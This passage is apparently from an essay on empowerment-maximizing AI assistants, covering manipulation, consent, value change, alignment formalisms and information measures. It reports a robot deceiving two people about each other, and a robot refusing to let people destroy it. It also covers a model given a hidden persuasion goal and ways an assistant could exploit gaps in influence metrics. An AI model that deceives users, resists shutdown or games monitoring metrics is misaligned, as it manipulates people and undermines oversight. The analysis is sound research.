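A designer might concede that empowering influence can be manipulative but argue that it is justified. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the best-known case of this kind for nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that make one option more likely without forbidding the others, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and his co-authors think the cafeteria nudge is plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. They don't think the same of nutrition labels, which encourage people to stop and think. They say a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

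*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) likewise separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. This allows a more modest version of the designers' defense, in which increasing someone's power can help justify an influence but can't show that it wasn't manipulation.

Psychologists have proposed an alternative to nudging, called boosting, that sounds closer to empowerment. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) describes boosts as interventions that build people's competence to make their own choices. For example, a patient can learn to restate a medical test's error rates as numbers of people out of a thousand, which makes it much easier to work out what a positive result means. A boost usually needs the person's cooperation, so it's hard to carry out in secret. Its effects can also last after the intervention ends, whereas people often return to their old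 choices once a nudge is removed.

The cycling lessons are a boost, and the rearranged news feed is a nudge. An empowerment score is higher for whichever method adds more bits, whether or not that method is a boost. Suppose an assistant could teach a commuter to navigate either by offering lessons or by occasionally pretending that the satellite signal had failed, so that the commuter had to find the way alone. The pretense might build the same skill faster, but without the cooperation that makes boosts respectful. A designer who wants boosts therefore has to restrict the assistant's methods as well as reward the result.

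Consent would solve many of these problems. In Carroll and colleagues' view, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. They give the example of a user who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. People can even consent to having things hidden from them. A commuter tired of the same traffic jam might ask the assistant to leave the usual route off the map for a month, and most people would then see hiding it as a service.

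Consent covers only what people had in mind when they gave it. Someone who ticks a box labeled "help me broaden my horizons" has probably agreed to be shown some unfamiliar articles and perhaps a few new routes, but hasn't agreed to be told invented stories about other people's regrets. The more an assistant learns by itself, the less its designers can tell users in advance what they're agreeing to. Asking afterward doesn't fully solve this, because the assistant's influence may have produced the approval.

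Without consent, the designers would have to rely on paternalism, the view that it can be right to interfere with people for their own good. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, thought that a passerby could stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. That justification depends on knowing what the person wants. An assistant that maximizes people's power is designed to work without knowing this, so its designers can't argue that the commuter would have wanted to avoid settling down. They can argue only that having more options is generally good for people, which is a much weaker reason to interfere, particularly with someone who has said what they want.

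### False beliefs that increase people's power

Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which their robot would raise people's power by deceiving them. Two people each have one goal, and each must either give way or stand firm. If both give way, each has a ¾ chance of reaching their goal. If only one stands firm, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a ⅓ chance. If both stand firm, each has a ⅙ chance.

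A person's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. They do better by giving way if they expect the other to stand firm, since ⅓ is more than ⅙, and by standing firm if they expect the other to give way, since 1 is more than ¾. Both people in the example are fully rational, and the robot can decide what each believes about the other.

The robot evaluates the results with a formula for several people's power taken together. In the version from Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, with its setting for inequality aversion at 1, this is

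combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person)

where the sum runs over the people. For a single person it equals that person's own power, and for several it depends most on whoever has the least. Since each person here has only one goal, their power is the logarithm of their squared chance of attaining it, using the usual exponent of 2.

| What the robot gets them to expect | What they do | Chances of success | Combined power |
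|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects the other to stand firm | Both give way | ¾ and ¾ | −1.8 bits |
| Both correctly expect one particular person to stand firm | One stands firm and the other gives way | 1 and ⅓ | −3.3 bits |
| Each expects the other to give way | Both stand firm | ⅙ and ⅙ | −6.2 bits |

The robot therefore does best by making each person wrongly expect the other to stand firm. Heitzig and Potham note that this also gives the pair a higher total chance of success than accurate beliefs would, and suggest that this might justify the deception. A person who didn't know which role they would have had with accurate beliefs could find the deception attractive, since it would raise their average chance of success from ⅔ to ¾. But the person who would have stood firm would no longer be certain to succeed.

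In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham list the possible manipulation of beliefs alongside other uncomfortable effects, such as the robot sometimes refusing to let people destroy it. They write that it is unclear whether people should consider these effects undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. The 2026 paper repeats the remark. Both papers also suggest that designers could add a penalty for false beliefs about what other people are likely to do.

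This would be manipulation on nearly every account. The robot hides what it is doing, gives both people beliefs that it knows are false, and chooses those beliefs only for their effect. The exception is the strict view that manipulation bypasses reason, because the two people reason perfectly from what they believe. The remark about undesirability is easier to accept if it is about whether the deception might be justified. A lie that keeps two drivers from racing each other onto a one-lane bridge may well be justified.

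As a general policy, though, this deception has serious problems. Each person may soon find out that the other gave way. If they then expect the same next time, both will stand firm and get the worst result in the table, unless the robot deceives them again. Once they learn that the robot lies about other people, they may stop believing it even when it tells the truth, including when it makes the commitments that Heitzig and Potham's robot would otherwise use to help people plan. An honest robot could offer to enforce an agreement that both give way, which would give each person the same ¾ chance with accurate beliefs, but the robot in the example doesn't have this option.

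The formula has no term for the deception. Designers could add being well informed to the list of goals, so that a deceived person would count as less powerful in that respect. But the robot would still deceive people whenever the gain on other goals was large enough.

### How current models treat people's values

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants support people's agency, meaning their capacity to shape their future deliberately. One of the six behaviors it covers is avoiding value manipulation. In each of the 500 tests of this behavior, a simulated user holds a strange but harmless value, such as a devotion to palindromes, and asks for help with a decision in which that value conflicts with something most people would prefer, such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and loses points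 if it steers the user toward the conventional choice. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored the responses.

The average score across 25 models was 42.1%. Results differed widely between developers:

| Developer | Number of models | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | 56.2% | 35.9–66.9% |
| xAI | 2 | 52.0% | 50.2–53.9% |
| Google | 4 | 50.0% | 33.6–65.1% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 47.6% | 37.9–57.1% |
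| Anthropic | 8 | 25.1% | 14.5–34.9% |

Anthropic's models scored lowest here, even though they supported agency best overall across the six behaviors. For instance, they were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user. Caution may explain part of both results, since an assistant that avoids making decisions for people may also avoid endorsing decisions that look foolish.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues later gave nine models from 2026 a smaller set of tests under different standing instructions. When instructed to support the user's autonomy and not to manipulate their values, the models scored on average 13.3 percentage points higher on this behavior than when instructed to follow requests directly without unnecessary caveats. The gap was 35.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the autonomy instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's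 score by 8.3 points. Several recent models can therefore steer people less when instructed to, so their default behavior is partly a choice by developers.

An assistant can score low without manipulating anyone in the philosophers' sense. If it says "you would save $400 a month by taking the other apartment", it gives a true reason openly, and the user can ignore it. Three of the four accounts would not count this as manipulation, and on Klenk's it would depend on why the assistant said it. The benchmark is closer to a test of whether assistants take unusual values seriously. It is still useful here because an empowerment assistant would constantly face the conflict in its tests. Someone who pays extra to live at number 1221 has less money for everything else, so a reward for keeping options open would favor the cheaper apartment. Sturgeon and colleagues rated how relevant different theories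 of agency were to each behavior, and gave empowerment 10 out of 10 for encouraging learning and 0 for avoiding value manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one condition, it was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The model could change what participants believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how likely it was to succeed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the two separately. An assistant could therefore use few manipulative phrases and still have a large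 effect on what people believe and do.

People's values may also shift when no one has given the model a hidden goal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities toward more personal concerns. A brief shift matters less than a lasting one, but an assistant that someone consults every day could renew the shift before it fades. HumanAgencyBench scores only one reply to each user, while newer benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026) test for manipulation over several turns, which is closer to how an assistant might gradually talk someone out of settling down.

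## Whose preferences should judge a change in preferences

Suppose an assistant spends several years steering a settled person toward new jobs, new towns and long trips, until the person values open options above almost everything else. The person would have objected to this beforehand but is now grateful. Even if the assistant used only honest methods, it is unclear whether the person ended up better off, because their earlier and later judgments conflict.

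In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues describe a more everyday case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is happier eating badly without worrying than being reminded to eat well. She would then be satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

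### Why neither self can have the final say

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a good nudge is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The test works well when people already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates such cases from ones where people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. In those cases, the test doesn't identify a single best nudge.

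The settled person would also have been content if the assistant had left them alone. People's approval of a change is good evidence that it was beneficial only if they would probably have disapproved of a harmful one. When the influence that changes people also makes them approve of the change, they would approve whether it was beneficial or harmful. A designer who relied on later approval would end up favoring the assistants that change people most thoroughly.

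Waiting before asking people whether they approve of a change can help if the assistant's influence wears off. For example, *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a shift in people's priorities that followed a conversation of at most ten minutes and had receded by the next task. But if the assistant has changed someone permanently, they will still be judging the change by their changed preferences a year later.

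Letting a person's earlier self veto the change would rule out too much, because education and therapy often give people values they didn't have before. Few adults would want their sixteen-year-old selves to have had a veto over everything they later came to care about. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

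### Scoring one event by several selves

To state the problem precisely, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens.

A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything about them that affects how they evaluate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

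T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, after the assistant takes action a, the world moves from s to s′ and the person moves from θ to θ′. One action can therefore change the world, the person or both. There is also a separate reward function for each cognitive state:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Each self a person could become can score any event, even one that happened before that self existed or will happen after it is gone, so every event has several scores. If no course of action is best according to all of these selves, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The designer then has to make an ethical choice about which formula to use to combine the scores.

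Take the person from the opening example, and let the assistant choose at the start of each year between two actions. It can leave the person alone, and they have a quiet year at home, or it can fill the year with searching for other places and jobs. A quiet year leaves the person settled, and a year of searching leaves them restless. The two selves rate the years as follows:

| | Quiet year | Year of searching |
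|---|---|---|
| Settled self | 6 | 1 |
| Restless self | 2 | 9 |

The person starts out settled, and the assistant plans for three years. If the initial self judges every year, three quiet years are worth 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 and three years of searching are worth 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the assistant should leave the person alone. If the self who begins each year judges it instead, three quiet years are still worth 18, but three years of searching are worth 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, because the person is restless from the second year on. The assistant should then unsettle them. Under either method, plans that mix quiet and searching years are worth less than the best unmixed plan.

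The second result is fragile. If the assistant planned for only two years, searching would be worth 10 and quiet years 12. The result also depends on comparing the two selves' ratings, and a 9 from the restless self may not mean more than a 6 from the settled one. Halving both of the restless self's ratings would leave that self's ranking of the years unchanged, but three years of searching would then be worth only 10. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between selves make sense. They add that if people knew how the assistant used their ratings, each self could exaggerate to get its way.

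### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which selves should count. The third column of the table applies each one to the three-year example.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Unsettles the person | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Myopic reward | The self at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Leaves them alone | Can still reward influence that pays off at once |
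| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves them alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Unsettles the person | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have been without the assistant | Leaves them alone | Gives up on improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how preferences develop | Leaves them alone | Often permits almost nothing |
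| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Requires knowing which self is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves them alone | Often permits almost nothing |

The real-time and myopic notions both use the person's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, where one irreversible action changes the person, an assistant following the real-time notion will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and can serve the changed person better on average. Planning only one step ahead removes many such incentives but not all. For example, clickbait satisfies people immediately but later makes them disillusioned with the site, so a shortsighted recommender has a reason to show it that a farsighted one may not have.

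Relying on initial preferences can go wrong in two ways. If the person in the example had started out restless, the assistant would keep them restless and unsettle them again if they calmed down. Relying on initial preferences can also lead an assistant to turn someone into a person who rejects the original goal. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. His assistant would push him into poetry and keep him there because his earlier self would approve, even though he was now miserable.

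*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also argues against anchoring an AI system to people's historical preferences. Across its experiments, stronger anchoring lowered the population's utility. But any measure of utility already takes some set of preferences as its standard, so the result can't show which self should have authority. HumanAgencyBench, an existing test of AI assistants, in effect favors the current self, since Sturgeon and colleagues give higher scores to assistants that follow the unusual value a user holds now.

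The final notion relies on later approval, so it has all the problems of that test. Carroll and colleagues consider it similar to how companies commonly train chatbots, by having people compare responses after reading them. A response that persuades readers to like it then gets the same rating as one that deserves to be liked.

Two of the notions use the path the person's preferences would have taken without the assistant. The natural shifts notion scores events by the preferences along that path, which allows for ordinary growing up. It still permits influence, because the man who wants to be a poet would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained notion forbids any departure from the path, so a tutor or therapist who followed it could do very little.

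A designer who is sure that one version of a person is right can count only that version's preferences. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would follow what people would want if they were idealized in several ways, such as knowing more and thinking faster. Nobody can consult these idealized people, and the designer has to decide which idealizations to apply.

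Under ParetoUD, every self the person could become must consider the assistant's policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Doing nothing always passes, and is sometimes the only policy that does. Of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate, the assistant should do nothing in four under ParetoUD and in all five under the constrained notion.

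Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Still, the problem is hard to avoid with a better formula, as they illustrate with two stories that have exactly the same states, actions and ratings. In one, the assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana off the couch when she is tired and doesn't want to be bothered, and she is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would object to the first case but not the second, yet any formula that uses only the states, actions and ratings must treat them alike.

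The settled person's ratings could also apply to someone whose "quiet year" is spent too anxious to leave the house and whose "year of searching" is a course of treatment they dread. Most people would want the assistant to encourage the change in that case, even though the ratings are the same.

### Whether an empowerment score avoids the choice

An assistant rewarded for empowerment doesn't use the ratings of either the settled self or the restless one, so its designers might say that it favors neither.

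Suppose the person can reliably attain only two goals in a quiet year, when they settle down, but eight in a year of searching. Their capability-based power is then 1 bit in a quiet year and 3 bits in a year of searching. Over three years, the totals are 3 bits and 9 bits, so the assistant makes the person restless. It has ranked the two lives by how many options each keeps, a standard the person accepts when restless but rejects when settled.

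The assistant would also do this if neither self wanted it. If the restless self in the earlier table rated a year of searching at 1 instead of 9, both selves would prefer quiet years. Under all eight notions, the assistant should then leave the person alone. This includes the privileged notion, whichever self the designer picks. But the power totals would still be 3 bits and 9 bits, and because the assistant ignores what people want, it would still fill every year with searching, overriding a preference that both selves share.

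In a Dynamic Reward MDP, the empowerment score is another formula for judging a person's history. It works like the privileged notion, except that it rates each year by the number of goals within reach, not by the preferences of one of the person's actual selves.

Defenders of empowerment could reply that options are useful to both selves, because someone who has kept eight goals within reach can still choose to settle down. This is a good reason to preserve options while a person is making up their mind. But the settled self wanted to live a settled life, not just to be able to. The assistant also has the same incentive at the start of every year, so it would keep discouraging the person from using the option it had preserved.

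### What makes a change of values legitimate

If no self can judge the change, it may be better to ask how it came about. Philosophers who work on personal change disagree about whether people can rationally make choices that will change their preferences.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they value. A childless person can't accurately imagine how being a parent would feel to them, and can't assume that their values will stay the same. They therefore can't compare the expected value of the two lives in the usual way. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

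The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to make such discoveries for themselves, which gives others a reason not to interfere in these choices. On his view, an assistant that steered a couple toward having a child would be open to much the same objection as one that steered them away.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, a discussion of nudges and the law, Paul and Sunstein (2025) say that the "as judged by themselves" test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people may be happy with whichever option they choose. They think comparing people's welfare might resolve some of these cases, although it may be impossible to measure two very different lives on one scale.

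Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic about reaching a rational decision. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, proposes treating a person as a collective made up of past, present and future selves, whose values have to be combined. In the two-selves example, a simple version would average the ratings, with a weight w for the settled self and 1 − w for the restless self:

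- quiet year: 6w + 2(1 − w)
- year of searching: 1w + 9(1 − w)

With equal weights, a quiet year is worth 4 and a year of searching is worth 5. The assistant should leave the person alone only if the settled self's weight is above about 58%. This gives a definite answer, but somebody has to choose the weight, and averaging makes sense only if the two selves' numbers are comparable. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person revises the weights at each decision, their plans may become inconsistent.

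Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies the approach to governments that nudge people into life-changing decisions. As Carroll and colleagues summarize his test, the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, giving some weight to their other selves each time. This weighting makes the test less strict than ParetoUD, because a settled person who gives some weight to the restless person they might become could agree to a change that their present values alone would reject.

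Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people work to change their own values. Someone might take a music appreciation class because they suspect that classical music is worth more than they can yet hear in it. Their present values don't fully justify the effort, but they still have reasons for it. Callard calls these reasons proleptic, meaning that the person acts in anticipation of a value they have only partly grasped. On this view, people can acquire new values through a rational process that they direct.

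Aspiration gives an assistant a clear and useful role. If a settled person suspects they are missing something and asks for help exploring, the assistant can plan trips and find people to talk to. The person in the opening example had no such suspicion. But aspiration can't be required for every acceptable change, since people also come to love subjects they never meant to study.

Nora Ammann's criterion for legitimate change is broader. She looks at how much the person determined the process themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One goes to concerts for weeks because he suspects the music has merit. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third keeps watching the jazz videos a recommender suggests until they are obsessed. Ammann considers the first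 change legitimate and the second illegitimate. She thinks the third has some features of each, because the viewer didn't set out to change and the recommender may have weakened their ability to stop.

An advantage of this criterion is that nobody has to decide whether loving jazz is good. An assistant can also fail it by being too cautious. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind. By this standard, an assistant would fail if it shielded a settled person from every unfamiliar idea or secretly unsettled them. The criterion is hardest to apply to slow influence, because someone may be free to stop it at any time but never notice it.

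In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, including Carroll, argue against treating human preferences as basic, because preferences are built out of other things, such as values and reasons, and can be unacceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. People already hold doctors and teachers to standards of this kind. A good teacher may try to make a student love mathematics, but an accountant shouldn't try to make a client love risk, even if the client would later approve. This could explain why Bob's and Diana's cases seem different, since Diana was using a personal trainer. The proposal leaves open how much a general-purpose assistant may do, because that role is new and people haven't agreed on its norms.

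### Tests and formal successors since 2024

Researchers have begun to turn these ideas into practical criteria. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments change over time, an AI system should follow some changes and ignore others, for example by giving more weight to judgments people made after considering all the information. To decide which changes to follow, designers have to know why a judgment changed, and a record of people's choices may not reveal that.

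*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, contains a rubric for judging such changes. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also counts a change if the model corrected a factual mistake and the user's values adjusted naturally. Asking whether the user reflected is better than asking only whether they approve. But a thoroughly persuaded user may feel that the new view is authentically theirs, so part of the rubric still relies on the user's later self to judge the change.

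*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) looks for a better method of influence by contrasting rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition. It considers inquiry the only general model so far for systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An assistant could ask a settled person what they would miss if they moved and what they would regret if they stayed. An assistant rewarded for empowerment would find it hard to do this honestly, because one answer would earn it more reward than the other.

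The most detailed formal successor to the Dynamic Reward MDP comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard some influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. In their model, a person's preferences have several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The model also tracks the person's beliefs separately, and it distinguishes the assistant's actions from the interface that designers give it. The assistant tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

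1. It must not create too much conflict between the layers of preference.
2. The person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast compared with some baseline, such as what would happen with a human tutor.
4. The assistant must not increase factual errors that shape what the person wants.
5. The less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it must protect their options.

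Manipulation can satisfy one limit more easily than several together. Bob would probably be satisfied at the end, as the second limit requires, but conspiracy theories would violate the fourth. The settled person is a harder case, because moving from town to town needn't involve false beliefs. Preventing manipulation then depends mostly on the third limit, and Kanwal and Tran leave its size and baseline for others to decide. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves something like addiction.

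The third limit also has gaps as written. It compares the person's average preferences when the assistant is present to their average preferences under the baseline. Suppose preferences run from 0 (settled) to 1 (restless) and the person would otherwise stay at 0.5. An assistant equally likely to push them to 0 or to 1 would leave the average at 0.5, so its measured influence would be zero. The formula meant to limit the speed of change instead limits how far preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time, so it would allow a sudden change as long as the change was small enough.

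Under the fifth limit, the assistant puts a person's options first only while it is unsure what the person wants, so empowerment has a smaller role than it would if the assistant were rewarded for it. This suits someone who is already undecided. But an assistant can also make a person undecided, and under this limit it would then keep that person's options open.

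## Whether information measures can tell influence from service

Judging a change in someone by their preferences requires choosing between their preferences before and after the change. Information measures avoid that choice because designers can calculate them from a record of who did what and when. If one of these measures gave different results for assistants that serve people and assistants that steer them, designers could use it to monitor assistants without deciding which preferences count.

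Suppose a driver has to cross a river with two bridges. Each morning exactly one bridge is open, and each is equally likely to be open. The driver can't see them from home, so they take whichever bridge their assistant names. The driver always gets across if the assistant always names the open bridge, and never does if it always names the closed one. In both cases the assistant names each bridge half the time and the driver follows its report, so the mutual information between the report and the driver's choice is 1 bit.

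Measuring information about the bridges instead of the reports doesn't help. The driver's choice carries 1 bit about which bridge is open whether the assistant always tells the truth or always lies, because an observer who knows that the assistant lies can work out the open bridge from the driver's mistake. Swapping the labels on one of two variables leaves their mutual information unchanged. The mutual information falls to zero if the assistant picks a bridge by tossing a coin, because the driver's choice is then unrelated to which bridge is open. This kind of measure can therefore detect advice that ignores the facts, but not advice that is consistently wrong.

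A driver who met a barrier every morning would soon start doing the opposite of what the assistant said, and would then cross as reliably as if the advice were honest. Consistently bad advice is more dangerous when its results are slow to appear or hard to see, as with advice about whether to settle down.

### Directed information

When two parties respond to each other, mutual information also doesn't show who influenced whom. Suppose the driver picks a bridge by tossing a coin on Monday. On Tuesday the assistant recommends Monday's bridge, but the driver ignores it and tosses the coin again. The recommendation and the two choices share 1 bit because the recommendation repeats Monday's choice, although the assistant had no effect on the driver.

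In 1990 the information theorist James Massey introduced directed information, which takes the order of events into account:

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

The X's are the assistant's recommendations and the Y's are the driver's choices. Each term measures how much the recommendations so far help an observer predict the driver's next choice, beyond what the driver's earlier choices reveal. In the example, the directed information is zero from the assistant to the driver and 1 bit from the driver to the assistant. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes heavy use of a conservation law, which is that the directed information in the two directions always adds up to the ordinary mutual information.

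One event can come before another without causing it, however. Suppose the assistant and the driver both hear the traffic news on the radio, the assistant repeats it aloud, and the driver acts only on the radio. The directed information from assistant to driver is still 1 bit a morning, because the assistant speaks before the driver leaves. According to *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011), records alone are enough to determine the effect of one set of variables on the rest of a system if little directed information flows from the rest back to that set. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the assistant's reports depend entirely on the radio.

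Even when directed information correctly identifies the assistant as the influence, it is 1 bit a morning whether the reports are accurate or reversed.

### From reaching goals to channel capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realized directed information ≤ channel capacity

- The attainment floor is a number of bits that rises with the person's capability-based power.
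- Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and everything that then happens. It measures how much an observer of events could learn about which goal the person was pursuing.
- Realized directed information is the flow from the person's actions to later events, given how the person actually behaves.
- Channel capacity is the maximum of that flow, as in channel-capacity empowerment.

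The floor holds because an observer could guess the person's goal by checking which goal came true. If people usually get what they want, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits. For a commuter who is equally likely to want any of four places and gets to the right one 90% of the time, the floor is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2 (with the exponent in the power formula set to 1).

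The other steps are simpler. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than the actions transmit. The last step is the same bound that keeps effective empowerment from exceeding capacity.

High power guarantees high revelation, but the reverse isn't true, and high capacity guarantees neither. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone wants gives a person 9 bits of capacity, while an interface that delivers any of the person's four goals gives only 3.7 bits.

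High revelation doesn't guarantee that people reach their goals either. For example, if an elevator goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten and otherwise gets stuck, and a passenger is equally likely to want the top or the basement, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires behind the buttons, a passenger who wants the top presses "top" and ends up in the basement nine times in ten. An observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits about what the passenger wanted, but the passenger now never reaches the right floor, down from 90% of rides.

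Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate these figures for a general interface with two goals. They also prove that, for any number of equally likely goals, reassigning which goal leads to which result never changes goal revelation. In the elevator, directed information and channel capacity also stay at 0.9 bits. Of the four quantities, only the attainment floor changes with the swap, falling from 0.53 bits to zero.

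The designers of the MIMI interface had noticed a one-step version of this problem in keyboards with scrambled keys. Their remedy assumes that confused people give erratic commands. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that measuring whether people reach their goals detects the scrambling without that assumption.

Elevators with crossed wires are rare, so how much the measures differ in ordinary conditions also matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible goals. On average, capacity was 0.59 bits, goal revelation was 0.50 bits, and the attainment floor was 0.27 bits. Capacity and goal revelation gave the same best situation in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor did so in 42%.

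Comparing this level of agreement to a coin flip understates it, since two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time. The situation with the highest floor also ranked, on average, above 96% of the others on revelation. But these environments favored the information measures, because every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had crossed any wires. An assistant that optimizes one of these measures has a reason to look for the unusual situations where that measure and the person's success diverge.

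### Why varied behavior is a poor sign of control

Realized directed information splits exactly into two parts:

directed information = goal revelation + goal-blind influence

Goal-blind influence is variation in a person's actions that affects events but is unrelated to their goal. It comes from exploring, making mistakes or choosing at random. Someone who always does the same thing in pursuit of the same goal has none of it, so all the information in their actions is about that goal.

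Consider again the commuter who wants to go to the office on 97% of trips and to each of three other places on 1%. Suppose an assistant distracts the commuter so that on one trip in five they forget where they were going and take one of the four roads at random.

| | Always goes where they want | Takes a random road on one trip in five |
|---|---|---|
| Directed information | 0.24 bits | 0.94 bits |
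| Goal revelation | 0.24 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Goal-blind influence | 0 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Trips that end at the right place | 100% | 85% |

The distraction nearly quadruples the directed information, but the commuter gets to the right place less often and their travels reveal less about what they want. The entropy bound explains why a reward for effective empowerment favors varied behavior. The split also shows that when someone's goals stay the same, any variation beyond what those goals require is goal-blind.

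Exploring can still be worthwhile, since a commuter who takes a wrong turn may find a better road. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula holds the person's goal fixed during each observed interaction, so it can't account for this benefit. A designer who wants to reward exploration could check whether people later get what they want more often.

An assistant rewarded for goal revelation instead of directed information wouldn't gain from such distractions. But low revelation isn't always bad for the person. People go to the same office to earn money, see friends or get out of the house, and an observer of their trips can't tell which. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, events can reveal at most 1 bit, however well the person does. An assistant rewarded for revelation would have a reason to get people to pursue each goal in a visibly different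 way, which would help an observer more than the people themselves.

### Plasticity

Each of these measures tracks a person's influence on their surroundings. Abel and colleagues instead measure influence on an agent, which they call plasticity. They define an agent's plasticity in a particular environment as the directed information from its observations to its actions. An agent that acts the same way whatever it observes has no plasticity.

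Abel and colleagues' main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. They treat the agent and the environment as the same kind of object, since each takes in the history so far and produces the next signal. Swapping the two therefore turns the formula for one's plasticity into the formula for the other's empowerment. If the assistant is the driver's only environment, the driver's plasticity is the assistant's empowerment over the driver, which is 1 bit a morning. This figure is the assistant's empowerment given how it actually behaves, not the maximum it could achieve. In their example of two poker players, a player with more chips can make more kinds of bet and so has more ways to influence the opponent, which raises how plastic the opponent can be.

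Plasticity and empowerment are also in tension. By the conservation law, the influence in both directions adds up to the mutual information between the two parties' signals, and this can't exceed the amount of information the signals can hold. With a choice of two bridges on each of ten mornings, the limit is 10 bits. If the assistant's reports are unpredictable and the driver follows all of them, the assistant's influence takes up all 10 bits, so the driver has no influence on what the assistant says.

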